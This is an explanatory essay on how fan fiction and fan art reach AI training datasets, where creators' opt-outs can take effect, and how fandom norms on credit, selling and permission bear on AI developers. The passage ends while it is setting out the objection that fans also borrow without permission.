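# Consent and opt-outs when creative communities' work is used to train AI models

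## How does a posted story or picture end up in a training set?

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. To train one, developers use a program that works through a very large collection of examples, called the training set, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the examples well. A text model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Many image models learn to recover a picture from a noisy copy of it, guided by a caption. Much of the training material comes from the open web, where fan writers, illustrators, photographers and other creative communities post their work.

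Few developers asked writers and artists before training on their work, and the dispute that followed is largely about consent. An opt-in rule lets a developer use a work only after its maker has agreed, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless its maker has refused. Most of the available tools are opt-outs, including the shared signal that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support in late October 2026, as Cooper (2026) describes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Several parties handle a story or picture between its upload and its use in training, and an opt-out works only if it reaches whoever is handling the work at the time.

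### A fan story

Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-profit, fan-run site for fanworks, which are stories, pictures and other works that fans make from someone else's characters or world and usually share for free. The site hosts over 15 million works, according to *FicSim* (2025), a study of similarity between long stories. When a writer posts a story there, any person or program with the address can open it unless the writer restricts it to logged-in users.

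A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and stores each page's HTML, the code that holds its text. Scraping is the broader term for automated downloading of pages or files in bulk. Some AI developers run their own crawlers to collect training data. Many also use data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organization that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives away the results. Its crawler, CCBot, makes a new pass about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's pass took two weeks and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole archive at over 300 billion pages.

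Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organization's crawler, CCBot, does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls. CCBot therefore cannot reach a story that only logged-in users can open. Skrenta also writes that CCBot obeys robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner asks named crawlers to stay out of some or all pages.

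Language model developers began to rely on this archive in 2019, when Google built the C4 dataset from a single Common Crawl snapshot and trained its T5 models on it. A year later, OpenAI reported that most of the training tokens (words and pieces of words) for GPT-3 came from filtered Common Crawl data, according to Common Crawl's timeline. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) ranked the archive among the most important sources of training data for generative AI. Developers still use it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl alongside the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot, and reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text.

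Common Crawl's archive also held stories from AO3. AO3's parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works, told users in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that after learning this, it added code in December 2022 to request that the crawler not return. It also limits how fast any one visitor can request pages. It does not try to block all scraping, because search engines and fans who back up stories to the Wayback Machine (a public store of old web pages) use much the same techniques as AI data collectors.

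Before Common Crawl's raw pages are used to train a model, someone has to turn them into a dataset, which usually means stripping out menus and advertisements, deleting duplicates and discarding text that looks like junk. Dataset builders also choose their sources, sometimes for practical reasons. *The Pile* (2021), which presents a large public collection of text for language models, considers adding fan fiction and describes it as a significant untapped resource, but leaves it out "on logistical grounds" because other data was easier to get. Another team with more time could have included it.

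A story can also reach a dataset without passing through Common Crawl. In 2025 a user of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, uploaded about 12.6 million publicly available AO3 works. The uploader, nyuuzyou, explains in *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* that they went through the site's work numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and kept whatever opened without a login. Each entry held the full text along with title, author, fandom and tags. Hugging Face disabled access after a copyright takedown notice. Researchers have adopted a rule of thumb based on when AO3 restricted crawling. The *FicSim* team, for example, took only stories that writers had started and finished after December 2022, the month of the restriction. That cutoff gives some indication of what Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, could have collected, but much less of what one person could have collected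 with a script.

### An illustration

A picture takes a longer route than a story because a web page's HTML contains a link to the image file, not the image itself, and the browser fetches the file separately. The link often comes with alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to visually impaired visitors. A crawler that stores only HTML saves the link and any alt text, but not the picture.

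LAION, a German non-profit research organization, built the dataset LAION-5B from those links and descriptions. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team searched Common Crawl's files for image links with alt text and detected the language of each description. Roughly 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures and could together process 12 to 18 million links an hour. The team discarded descriptions shorter than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes.

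The main filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a piece of text into two vectors (lists of numbers), *u* and *v*. The better the text fits the picture, the more nearly the vectors point the same way. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A score of 1 means the vectors for the picture and its text point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The filter dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. An illustrator's picture was probably more likely to pass if it had a careful description for blind visitors instead of a file name.

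The published dataset is in effect a long table. Each row holds a picture's web address, description, height and width, CLIP score, and software estimates of whether it has a watermark or is unsafe for work, but not the picture itself. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and states that LAION discarded the images after scoring them. On that basis LAION tells people who want their pictures removed that there is "nothing to remove", although it does delete entries on privacy grounds, for example when a picture shows the person who complains. LAION's description of the datasets is accurate, but it did download the pictures to score them, and the same page recommends a tool, img2dataset, for downloading the images from their addresses.

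Developers who want to train on the listed pictures do that second download themselves. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, including one that LAION had selected with a program that predicts how attractive a picture is. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against building deployed systems on it without careful study, but nothing in a list of web addresses enforces this advice.

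The second download also weakens the illustrator's connection to the work, as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains. The downloading program goes straight to the server that stores the image file. It does not open the page on which the illustrator posted it, and it usually does not read the site's robots.txt. The dataset does not record which page a link came from, so a credit line or a "do not repost" notice beside the picture is lost. The file at an address can change between listing and download, so a link to a picture of a cactus may later return one of a platypus. A picture posted on several websites has several addresses, and each needs a separate refusal. Spawning runs a do-not-train registry (a central list of works whose makers refuse AI training), so it has an interest in showing that robots.txt falls short. However, its account of the missing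 information matches the list of fields that Schuhmann and colleagues published.

Some image developers combine all of these routes. Midjourney, which sells a popular image generator, reports training on more than a billion images, including "visual art works, illustrations". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the sources as public datasets, the company's own crawling, and data it licensed or bought. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure under California law, adds that collection began in 2022 and that the company removes duplicates and low-quality images. Midjourney says it excludes sources that have opted out through controls such as robots.txt, but it declines to name its crawlers, citing confidentiality. Site owners who want to block only Midjourney therefore have no crawler name to list in robots.txt.

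For most models, creators cannot check whether their work was used in training. EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects and grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80, and lists 46 models for which it believes the law requires a summary but could find none. On a scale from A+ to F, it gave Midjourney a D for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C. Both companies listed .com, .org and .net as the most relevant domains they had crawled, so an illustrator with a .com address can learn very little from this answer about whether their work was used.

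### Crawlers that come for other reasons

Only some of the AI programs that open a web page are collecting training data. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort AI crawlers by purpose in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, and OpenAI runs one of each type. GPTBot is its training crawler. OAI-SearchBot, an AI search crawler, gathers pages so that ChatGPT's search feature can find and link to them. ChatGPT-User, a user-triggered fetcher, opens a page when a user's question calls for it. OpenAI lets site owners set separate rules for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, so a comic artist can appear in ChatGPT's search results and still refuse training. For ChatGPT-User, the company warns that "robots.txt rules may not apply", since a person triggered the visit.

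In practice these purposes are harder to keep apart. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. Liu and colleagues note that when a company promises not to train on pages collected for search, a site's owner cannot verify that it keeps the promise. They add that a page fetched for a user could still end up in training data if the company later trains on its chat logs.

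Chatbots also answer from stored copies. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that showed each visiting program different invented details. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to tell which program had supplied which chatbot. Once a search index held a page, blocking the scrapers or taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of the answers. So a writer who sees a chatbot summarize a story cannot conclude that the developer trained on it, because the chatbot may have just opened the page or found an older copy in a search index.

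### Where a refusal can take effect

People in the AI supply chain can act on an opt-out at three stages: when a program fetches a page, when someone builds or cleans a dataset, and when a developer trains a model. A claim that a company "honored" an opt-out means something different at each stage.

A program honors a site's refusal by not fetching its pages. AO3 has asked this of Common Crawl. If Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, complies, it collects no more AO3 stories, but the copies from earlier visits are not removed. The refusal also has no effect on a program that never reads it, such as one that downloads images from a list of addresses.

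When someone builds or cleans a dataset, honoring a refusal means leaving the work out of that dataset or its next version. The work remains in any older versions that already include it. Common Crawl, for example, does not edit its published files. After a removal request, Skrenta writes, it drops the addresses from later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. Skrenta was answering an article in *The Atlantic* that accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers about removals. Skrenta rejects the accusation but confirms that the text stays in the old files. Similarly, LAION can delete entries from data it controls, but not from past releases that people share by torrent.

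Honoring a refusal when training a model means checking each item against current refusals just before using it. Spawning argues for checking at this stage above the others because developers may download data months or years after someone listed it, and a maker may have refused in the meantime. In *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION*, Spawning supports its argument with a German court's view that making a dataset and training on it are separate acts. Spawning also supplies software for these checks, which protect makers only from developers who choose to run them.

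Company statements often cover one of these points and leave the others open. The EU's summary form asks developers how they respected refusals before and during data collection, including refusals that apply to datasets they got from third parties. In its answer for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes only ClaudeBot's behavior, stating that it follows robots.txt "where appropriate" and respects paywalls, passwords and similar barriers. The answer does not address the image and caption datasets that the same form lists among the model's sources.

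Even a perfect check at all three points would leave existing models as they are, because removing a work from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Each training example slightly adjusts the same parameters, so a story or picture is not stored in a separate place from which it could later be deleted. To be sure of removing one work's effect, the developer would have to train the model again without it. AO3 sent its request to Common Crawl more than two years after OpenAI described GPT-3. If OpenAI's filtered data included any AO3 stories, the request came too late to keep them out of that model.

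## What do creative communities expect about credit, money and permission?

Fan writers and artists had rules about reusing each other's work long before AI developers began to collect it. Most of these rules are social norms, which a group's members expect each other to follow and enforce themselves, whether or not the rules are also law. Researchers have studied these norms most closely in transformative fandom, the communities that make fanworks.

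Fiesler and Bruckman (2019), in *Creativity, Copyright, and Close-Knit Communities*, interviewed 15 fan creators found on the blogging site Tumblr and the older online journal site LiveJournal. They identified three unwritten rules on copying: give credit, do not sell, and do not draw too much attention to the community. Most of the 15 were women and most lived in the United States, according to slides for their later talk, *Copyright, Creativity, and Close-Knit Communities* (2020). Fiesler's 2015 dissertation, *The Role of Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities*, reports the interviews at greater length, treats asking permission as a fourth norm, and counts the answers to some questions. Fifteen people are too few to show what share of all fans agrees, but their answers were almost unanimous on several points.

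### Credit and the gift economy

Fans mostly give their work away. Scholars describe fandom as a gift economy, in which readers repay people for their work with comments, attention, credit and sometimes works of their own. Citing the fan scholar Tisha Turk, Marsh and Lerner (2023) explain in *Privacy Norms of Transformative Fandom* that the recipient of a gift online is the whole community. Moderating a forum or collecting links counts as a gift too. Credit matters a great deal because writers get little else. One of Fiesler's interviewees had a friend who felt that another fan had taken her idea for a storyline, and the friend was angry because the other fan earned more standing from it.

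Fans apply the norm of giving credit unevenly. They seldom credit Marvel in a story about the Avengers, since every reader knows who owns the characters, but they insist on naming a fellow fan whose picture inspired a story. Passing off another fan's writing as your own is among the worst offenses. US law gives most creators no general right to credit, yet Fiesler found fans who confused their norm with the law, thinking that a credit line made copying more likely to be fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. In *Architecture and Morality*, Tushnet, a legal scholar who co-founded the non-profit behind AO3, calls credit the most widely shared fan value concerning intellectual property, though a flexible one. AO3's rules accept implicit credit, so a writer can use a famous line from *Star Wars* without a footnote.

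A larger survey, reported in *Ethical and privacy considerations for research using online fandom data* (Dym and Fiesler, 2020), supports the interviews on this point. It questioned 4,117 fan fiction readers and writers recruited through Tumblr and Twitter. When other fans reshare or remix their work, 90 percent want credit under their pseudonym. The figure is lower for use by outsiders, at 60 percent for research and 51 percent for journalism, and about a third of respondents answered that it depends.

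Credit does not make every copy acceptable. Marsh and Lerner read 62 fan essays and comment threads, about 264,000 words written between 2006 and 2022, and found near-universal agreement that nobody should repost another person's whole story on a current archive, even with the author's name on it. Fans in these discussions called this plagiarism. They used the word more broadly than its dictionary definition, to cover taking control of where a work appears as well as lying about who made it.

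### Why fan art may be sold and fan fiction may not

All 12 of Fiesler's interviewees with a strong opinion about selling fanworks opposed selling fan fiction, but ten of them had no objection to selling fan art, and many of those ten remarked on the inconsistency. Artists have long sold paintings of television characters at fan conventions, and they now take commissions online. None of the interviewees was sure why art is different. Some supposed that it takes more work or creativity. Others thought that a new story stays closer to the original because the original is also a story. One fan traced the rule against selling fan fiction to the years before the web, when fans mailed each other stories and put out free newsletters. Fiesler doubts that the law would systematically treat the two media differently.

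Fear of lawsuits explains part of the norm. Many fans believe that a use is lawful as long as nobody profits, but a noncommercial use is only easier to defend as fair use, not automatically safe. Fans have also objected to legal sales. Amazon's Kindle Worlds licensed certain television shows and other works so that fans could sell stories about them, and many fans still disapproved. E. L. James's novel *Fifty Shades of Grey* began as free fan fiction about the *Twilight* books. The published version probably took nothing from *Twilight* that copyright protects, yet it caused a long dispute. Jones, in *Fifty Shades of Exploitation* (2014), describes the conflict as one between fans who hold to the gift economy, in whose view James had taken back a gift, and people who use fandom to sell their work.

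Fans disagree about what counts as selling. Interviewees accepted charity auctions, in which a fan writes a story for someone who donates to flood relief, because the writer keeps none of the money. A writer who asked readers for donations to replace a stolen laptop met fierce criticism. Tushnet argues that fandom was never purely noncommercial, since fan sites have to pay for servers and some, such as FanFiction.net, carry advertising.

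### Permission from fans, but not from studios

All ten interviewees who gave Fiesler an opinion on the question said people should ask before building on another fan's story, for example by writing a sequel. They do not ask the studio or novelist whose characters they borrow. Some novelists, including Anne Rice and George R. R. Martin, have publicly objected to fan fiction. Two interviewees thought fans should defer to such objections, while eight felt strongly that they need not. One interviewee defended treating fans and original producers differently because the producers got paid and fans work for free, but said she could see the double standard.

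US law, site policy and community norms give different answers on whether a fan needs permission to remix a work, as Fiesler (2015) laid out in a talk. US law does not require permission for a remix that is fair use. Site policy may tell fans to follow an author's wishes if they know them, which is an opt-out rule. The community norm is opt-in, since it forbids remixing another fan's work without explicit permission. Some fan sites have let professional novelists opt out for years. FanFiction.net, for example, blocks stories based on the books of listed authors who object. AO3 accepts such stories even if the novelist objects, because it considers noncommercial fanworks fair use.

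Tushnet reports more disagreement about permission among fans than Fiesler's ten interviewees showed. A major argument broke out when a *Stargate Atlantis* community invited people to rewrite existing fan stories, with credit. Defenders of the permission rule argued that fan authors have neither money nor cultural recognition, only the story, and so deserve more control over their work than a studio does over its own. Their opponents found this hypocritical, or held that a story belongs partly to its audience once its author has told it. Fans have had similar arguments over podfic, a recording of someone reading another fan's story aloud. As a partial compromise, AO3's designers let the maker of a podfic mark it as related to the written story, and the story's author decides whether the story's page links to it.

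Expectations about permission also depend on the medium. Writers usually thank fans who illustrate their stories without asking, as long as the fans credit them, but usually complain about sequels written without permission. Among fan video editors, even using a song that another editor has already used for the same show can be a breach of etiquette. One interviewee learned this from an angry editor after posting a video, and now searches YouTube before starting a new one.

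### Enforcement without courts

Fan communities enforce their norms mainly through reputation. A fan who spots a stolen picture on Tumblr may share the post with a note naming the real artist, which other fans then pass on. The note spreads furthest when someone with many followers shares it. On LiveJournal, one community kept a list of known plagiarists. Several of Fiesler's interviewees independently told the story of a fan fiction writer whom fans had accused of plagiarism many years earlier. One interviewee had not belonged to those fandoms at the time, and another said that fans still call the writer a plagiarist although she is now a published author.

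Some corrections are milder, as when a writer who finds an unauthorized sequel messages its author to ask why they did not get in touch first. Fiesler draws on the criminologist John Braithwaite, who distinguished shaming that drives offenders out from shaming that teaches them to do better and keeps them in the group. She suggests the second kind suits close-knit fandoms best, because members care about belonging to them. One interviewee worried about fans who "send out the pitchforks" over an honest mistake, though she thought this was rare.

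Site staff handle some cases. An interviewee who felt that someone had copied her went to the moderators, who dealt with it. FanFiction.net removes a story if users report that its author took someone else's and changed the names. These formal powers work best when the people running a site share its users' norms. Fiesler's interviewees tended to agree with the copyright rules of fan-run sites such as AO3 and disagree with those of YouTube and Instagram.

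Fans have several reasons to settle matters this way. They expect much from each other that US law does not require, such as a credit line or a polite request. Their own legal position is also uncertain, because a fan who sued over a stolen story would be inviting a court to examine their own use of someone else's characters. Every interviewee who had posted remix videos on YouTube had received a copyright claim on at least one, and none of them contested it. Pham (2021), in *Copyright Observance in the Digital Age*, compared the terms of ten fan fiction sites with members' discussions in four communities, and argues that strong copyright norms help keep rights holders from taking an unwelcome interest. Another reason, according to Bruckman in a Georgia Tech account of the research, is that what a community believes and does "can actually affect what is judged legal."

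Fans may overestimate the legal danger. Tushnet notes that rights holders rarely send threatening letters and have backed down when fans found lawyers. In *Everything I Needed to Know* (2018), Fiesler concludes that fear of other fans deters misconduct more than fear of copyright law does, except among video editors, who face YouTube's quick takedowns. She also withdraws her prediction from ten years earlier that newer online communities would regulate themselves as fandom does. She now doubts they will, because fandom's norms had decades to form in a close-knit group that avoided publicity.

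Shaming works only on people who have something to lose in the group. One interviewee described accused plagiarists who stayed because they were popular with readers who took no part in policing plagiarism. Outsiders have even less reason to care, though fans did defeat FanLib, a commercial fan fiction site that media industry insiders started with $3 million in funding. It closed in 2008, about a year after its launch, following an intense backlash from fan writers. But FanLib needed fans to contribute their stories. A company that downloads stories from AO3 doesn't need their cooperation and has no standing among them to lose, whatever it may owe them morally.

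### Public posts and their intended readers

The secrecy norm seems odd for a community that publishes on the open web. In practice, it means not pushing fanworks on copyright owners or the people portrayed, and not exposing other fans to people who might mock or harm them. Tushnet thinks the fear of too much visibility has faded since *Fifty Shades of Grey* made fan fiction widely known, but the privacy research suggests that individual fans still have plenty to worry about.

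Fewer than one in ten of Dym and Fiesler's respondents used their real name in fandom. Their most common privacy concern, at 34.5 percent, was that people in their offline lives would find out what they read, make or share. Another 14 percent feared exposure of something else about themselves, such as their sexual orientation. Only 6.7 percent had no concerns. The percentages for all the options total about 100, so they may be shares of answers rather than of people, in which case the share of people with no concerns was somewhat higher. Privacy violations were much less common than worries about them, with 5.9 percent saying they had experienced one in fandom.

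These fans most feared their work reaching the wrong audience, by which they often meant hostile fans rather than strangers. One interviewee recalled a university course that put fan stories on its syllabus without telling the writers, who then received comments from students unfamiliar with their fandoms' etiquette. Respondents were more comfortable with academic research than with journalism, and with statistical studies than with studies that quote individuals. This last preference may not extend to AI training, even though training also draws on huge numbers of works at once. Dym and Fiesler asked about research and journalism, before generative AI was widely available, and fans' answers depended heavily on who was using the work and whether fandom would benefit. Fewer than 5 percent named a concern that was not on the survey's list, and the most common of these was how private companies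 might use their data.

Marsh and Lerner found that fans disagree about what posting in public permits. Some think anyone may share a public post, particularly on a site where the author could have locked it. Others would ask before linking to an old or emotional post, because its author wrote it for a small circle in a different period of the internet. Fans worry less about linking to stories and art, because most assume the maker wants people to see them. Etiquette also depends on the size of the audience. A popular fandom newsletter routinely asked first, because one link could send thousands of readers to a person's journal.

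Some fans post a linking policy on their profile, stating whether others may link to, quote or record their work. Unlike a Creative Commons license, which sets legal conditions for reuse, a linking policy depends on readers' goodwill. Researchers who come from fandom have adopted similar practices. Kristina Busse recounts in *The Ethics of Studying Online Fandom* (2018) that when she and Karen Hellekson founded the journal *Transformative Works and Cultures* in 2007, they gave the community's standards priority in its attribution policy. The journal recommends asking fans before discussing their works. Dym and Fiesler advise the same where it is practical, and otherwise suggest leaving out the author's name and paraphrasing posts so that a search cannot find them.

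Fans have also disagreed among themselves about opt-outs. The Organization for Transformative Works, the fan-run non-profit behind AO3, rescues fan archives that are about to close by importing their contents. Volunteers try to contact each author, and if they get no reply, they import the story under a placeholder account. Authors can later claim their stories or have them removed. Some fans think silence should not count as consent, even in a project with no money at stake. They object that an author gave permission to the old archive and not to AO3, and may not know that the story is still online. Others put more weight on saving the community's history.

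### Artists and musicians

Visual artists share only some of these norms. On Tumblr, a user can reblog a picture, which keeps it attached to the artist's post, or save the file and upload it again, which fans call reposting. Interviewees regarded reposting without a source as one of the basic offenses on the site, and one had also seen people get upset when someone removed an artist's watermark and claimed the picture. Some artists extend the norm to style, which copyright does not generally protect. One interviewee said that if someone copied her style without permission, she would ask them to credit her, ask next time or take the picture down. She had seen communities turn on people for it several times. The norm against selling hardly applies to artists who take commissions, who may lose income as well as recognition when someone copies their work without permission.

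Five musicians Fiesler interviewed from OverClocked ReMix, a site for remixes of video game music, differed more sharply from the fan writers. They also valued credit and spoke respectfully of the original composers. But nearly all wrote original music too, and when Fiesler raised copyright, they tended to talk about protecting their own work. They talked less about community. The site has written guidelines on how much a remix may copy, a panel of judges decides what to publish, and members leave enforcement to the moderators. Selling remixes without a license rarely came up because members knew not to do it.

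In *Understanding Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities* (2015), Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman analyzed 339 forum posts about copyright from eight art, music, video and writing sites. They saw signs that norms and legal knowledge also varied from site to site, though they did not compare the sites systematically. Norms also shift as people move between platforms. One of the fans in the dissertation interviews found Tumblr users much stricter about credit than LiveJournal users had been.

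Nearly all of this evidence comes from English-speaking communities. Only 5 of the 339 forum posts mentioned the law of a country other than the United States, and Fiesler and colleagues warn that copyright norms can differ widely between cultures. Tushnet, who writes mainly about Western media fandom, cites research that found similar habits in fandoms elsewhere, including using pseudonyms and policing commercial activity.

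## Why should a community's norms bind an AI developer?

Fans can shame another fan who breaks a norm, but they have little influence over a company that takes no part in fandom. Anything a developer owes fan writers and artists must therefore rest on reasons that also apply to outsiders. Critics of scraping have offered several such reasons, and all of them face serious objections.

### What training does to each norm

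A fan who borrows another fan's idea can credit that person, but a language model normally cannot identify the stories behind its output, because the output carries no record of which training examples mattered. Black and Jacobs (2025), in *Fans and AI*, recount how fans found in 2023 that Sudowrite, a paid writing tool built on several language models, produced specific details of the Omegaverse, a kind of fictional world that began among fans of the television series *Supernatural* in 2010. The details suggested that the training data included fan fiction, but did not show which writers deserved credit.

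Sudowrite also charges a subscription, so customers were paying for text shaped in part by stories that fans had given away. Black and Jacobs ask why others should profit from fanworks when the makers do not. They compare Sudowrite with WordStream, a for-profit site whose owner, Cliff Weitzman, took hundreds of stories from AO3 in late 2024 and added AI-generated covers, summaries and audio versions. WordStream took the stories themselves, much like the reposting that fans already condemned. A model usually produces new text, so critics of Sudowrite have to explain what is wrong when no reader receives a copy of the original.

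Training also takes a work beyond the audience it was made for. For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 North American writers, including novelists, poets and fan fiction writers. Whenever the writers talked directly about an audience or a reader, they meant a human one. One had written through several gender transitions and was comfortable with people reading the old work online, where they could see how old it was, but feared that a model would strip out that context and that others could use the result against trans people.

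### What writers could expect

A fan who posted a story in 2012 knew that search engines would copy it. Before ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, almost everyone on the web let crawlers in because they wanted people to find their pages, according to *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024). In return for the copy, the search engine brought the writer readers. A developer who trains on the same page relies on openness that the writer offered for a different purpose.

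Expectations change, however. Most people who post a story today have probably heard of AI scraping, and if a practice becomes acceptable once people expect it, developers can make scraping acceptable by doing enough of it. The usual reply is that people can predict a wrong without agreeing to it, as a cyclist may expect thieves on a certain street. Gero and colleagues saw this in their interviews, where one novelist who found their work in Books3, a dataset of pirated books, emailed their agent to object while admitting that the agent could probably do nothing. The reply works, but it needs a separate account of what writers are entitled to expect. Without one, the argument from expectations protects older works, whose makers could not have foreseen training, much better than new ones.

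### Contextual integrity

In one such account, from privacy theory, Nissenbaum (2019) holds in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, a condition she calls contextual integrity. She describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, the condition on which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "for sale". If a new practice changes any of these five parameters in a way the setting's norms do not allow, she counts it as a violation on its face, even if the information was never secret.

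The theory offers an answer to people who argue that anything public is free to use. Anyone could always read court records at the courthouse, but putting them online changes who receives them and on what terms. A person in the street can see the passers-by who see them, but can't see who is watching through a video camera. When a company trains on a fan story, the sender and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient changes from readers, many of them fans, to that company. The transmission principle also changes, from a gift for which readers give comments and credit in return to bulk copying for the company's own product.

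Nissenbaum's five parameters do not include how the recipient uses the information, which matters for training. A company that runs a search engine and trains models may receive the same page from the same writer for both purposes, so only the use differs. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter and that she is increasingly persuaded.

A new flow of information that breaks existing norms is not necessarily wrong, since many new flows do good. Nissenbaum therefore compares the old practice with the new one, asking who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the change serves the purposes of the setting. In her example of medicine, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, so confidentiality serves health care as well as the patient. Similarly, after the Sudowrite episode a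 number of fans restricted their stories on AO3, which makes the stories harder for newcomers to find and so hurts readers who had no view on AI.

Nissenbaum wrote her theory for personal information, so it applies less well to a drawing of a dragon, which discloses little about the person who drew it. It fits best where the work reveals something about its creator, as with the writer who feared losing the context of their earlier work.

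In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, law professor Diamantis raises a more basic problem, arguing that the theory is too indeterminate to protect anyone in court and would end up favoring companies. When a technology is new, the person applying the theory must first find an older setting that resembles it, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries. A developer accused of scraping AO3 would compare itself to a student in a library. Fans would compare it to FanLib, the commercial site that met a backlash from fan writers. The choice of comparison settles much of the case, and Diamantis expects the richer side, which goes to court more often, to argue better for its own.

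Diamantis offers no rival theory and allows that every alternative may be worse. The criticism also concerns judges rather than developers, but a developer judging its own case would be at least as tempted to pick the convenient comparison. Nissenbaum's presumption in favor of settled norms does not remove this difficulty, because the web had a settled habit of open crawling while fandom had a settled habit of asking. Nissenbaum's theory does show that public posting alone does not justify training, though it leaves a good deal of judgment about what would.

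### Fairness and respect

AO3 exists because volunteers run it and writers fill it without pay, under rules that include not selling the stories. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrain themselves under shared rules, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. On this view, a company that sells a product trained on fan stories benefits from other people's refusal to sell them without showing the same restraint.

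Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot place strangers under an obligation by giving them benefits they never asked for. This objection is weaker when a developer has sent a program to fetch the stories. A stronger objection is that scraping a story, unlike grazing sheep on common land, leaves it intact for the next reader.

Fans reply that the exchange between writers and readers needs protecting. Thelot (2023), in *Fanfiction After AI*, describes a loop in which readers request stories, writers supply them and readers respond. A reader who gets the story from a chatbot drops out of this loop. It is unclear how often this happens, and Thelot also quotes a fandom analyst who expects people to keep writing, since fans still add stories about couples who already have hundreds. So far, the damage to the commons is more of a risk than a measured loss.

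AI companies also make fairness complaints. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, from the US privacy organization EPIC, notes that OpenAI objected when the Chinese developer DeepSeek used data without authorization to build a model, while defending its own scraping in court. This inconsistency makes it awkward for OpenAI to argue that taking without authorization harms nobody, though it does not prove the fans right, because OpenAI could drop either position.

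Other critics appeal to respect for authorship. The Authors Guild (2025), a US writers' organization that is suing OpenAI, argues that training without permission takes away authors' right to decide "who gets to use their work and how". That claim is too broad, because readers review, quote, parody and imitate books without asking, and fan fiction could not exist if it required permission.

The writers Gero and colleagues interviewed made a narrower claim. They did not think every use needs consent, and one novelist disliked being "very rigid around intellectual property" because all art inspires other art. When someone built on their work, they expected some mix of credit, payment and creative control, or at least the sense that a person who admired the work had engaged with it. Training on scraped text offers none of these. Those who made a living from writing mostly wanted to be paid,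 and one romance novelist compared AI training to foreign rights, which publishing contracts cover separately. Others cared more about content. One fan fiction writer was disturbed that models take in "deeply personal" writing with so little care.

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) uses consent, credit and compensation as the standard for treating creative workers fairly. Most fan writers would refuse compensation, so respecting them depends on asking for their consent and crediting them.

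### Do the norms bind only members?

A developer can object that it never joined the community. Some fan norms do apply only to members. Fan video editors may frown on using a song that another editor has already set to the same show, but nobody thinks an outsider who does so has done wrong.

The best reply is that outsiders already have general duties, such as not exploiting people's generosity and not using what they shared in ways that harm them. Fan norms are not laws for everyone, but they show an outsider what those duties require in a particular community, much as a host's customs show a guest what would be rude. On this reading, the rule against selling other people's gifts plausibly binds a developer, but the rule about songs does not, because no general duty supports it.

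Members also disagree about AI. Six of the 33 writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed felt ambivalent or positive about training because they believe in making information free. One novelist was pleased to have influenced how "this machine thinks". Several cared a great deal whether a company or a non-profit did the training. Two writers from groups underrepresented in publishing and in model output were enthusiastic about adding their work. But many of the queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) wanted to stay out, even though others had criticized datasets for leaving queer people out. The queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) unanimously opposed training without consent and compensation.

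Fans also use the tools. Lamerichs (2023), in *Generative AI and the Next Stage of Fan Art*, found that Reddit users happily shared AI-generated *Star Trek* pictures, while other fans objected to AI being trained on their art without permission and to people selling the results.

These studies are small and recruited different people, so they cannot show how opinion divides overall. Still, much of the disagreement is about whether to say yes, not whether someone should ask. One poet in Gero and colleagues' study said they would be much more interested in opting in if they knew what the work was for. Asking each maker suits both those who would agree and those who would refuse, while training on everything suits only those who would agree. The exception is a writer who thinks nobody needs permission to learn from published work, a view more common among writers than the public argument suggests.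 Whether a maker's silence can count as an answer is discussed later, with opt-outs.

### The objection that fans take too

Fans write about characters they do not own, usually without asking, and many continue when a novelist objects. In 1992 the media scholar Henry Jenkins called fans "poachers" and meant it as a compliment. Thelot calls it paradoxical that the same people protest when a company uses their stories without asking. The objection is that if fans may use Disney's characters without permission, a company may use fans' stories the same way.

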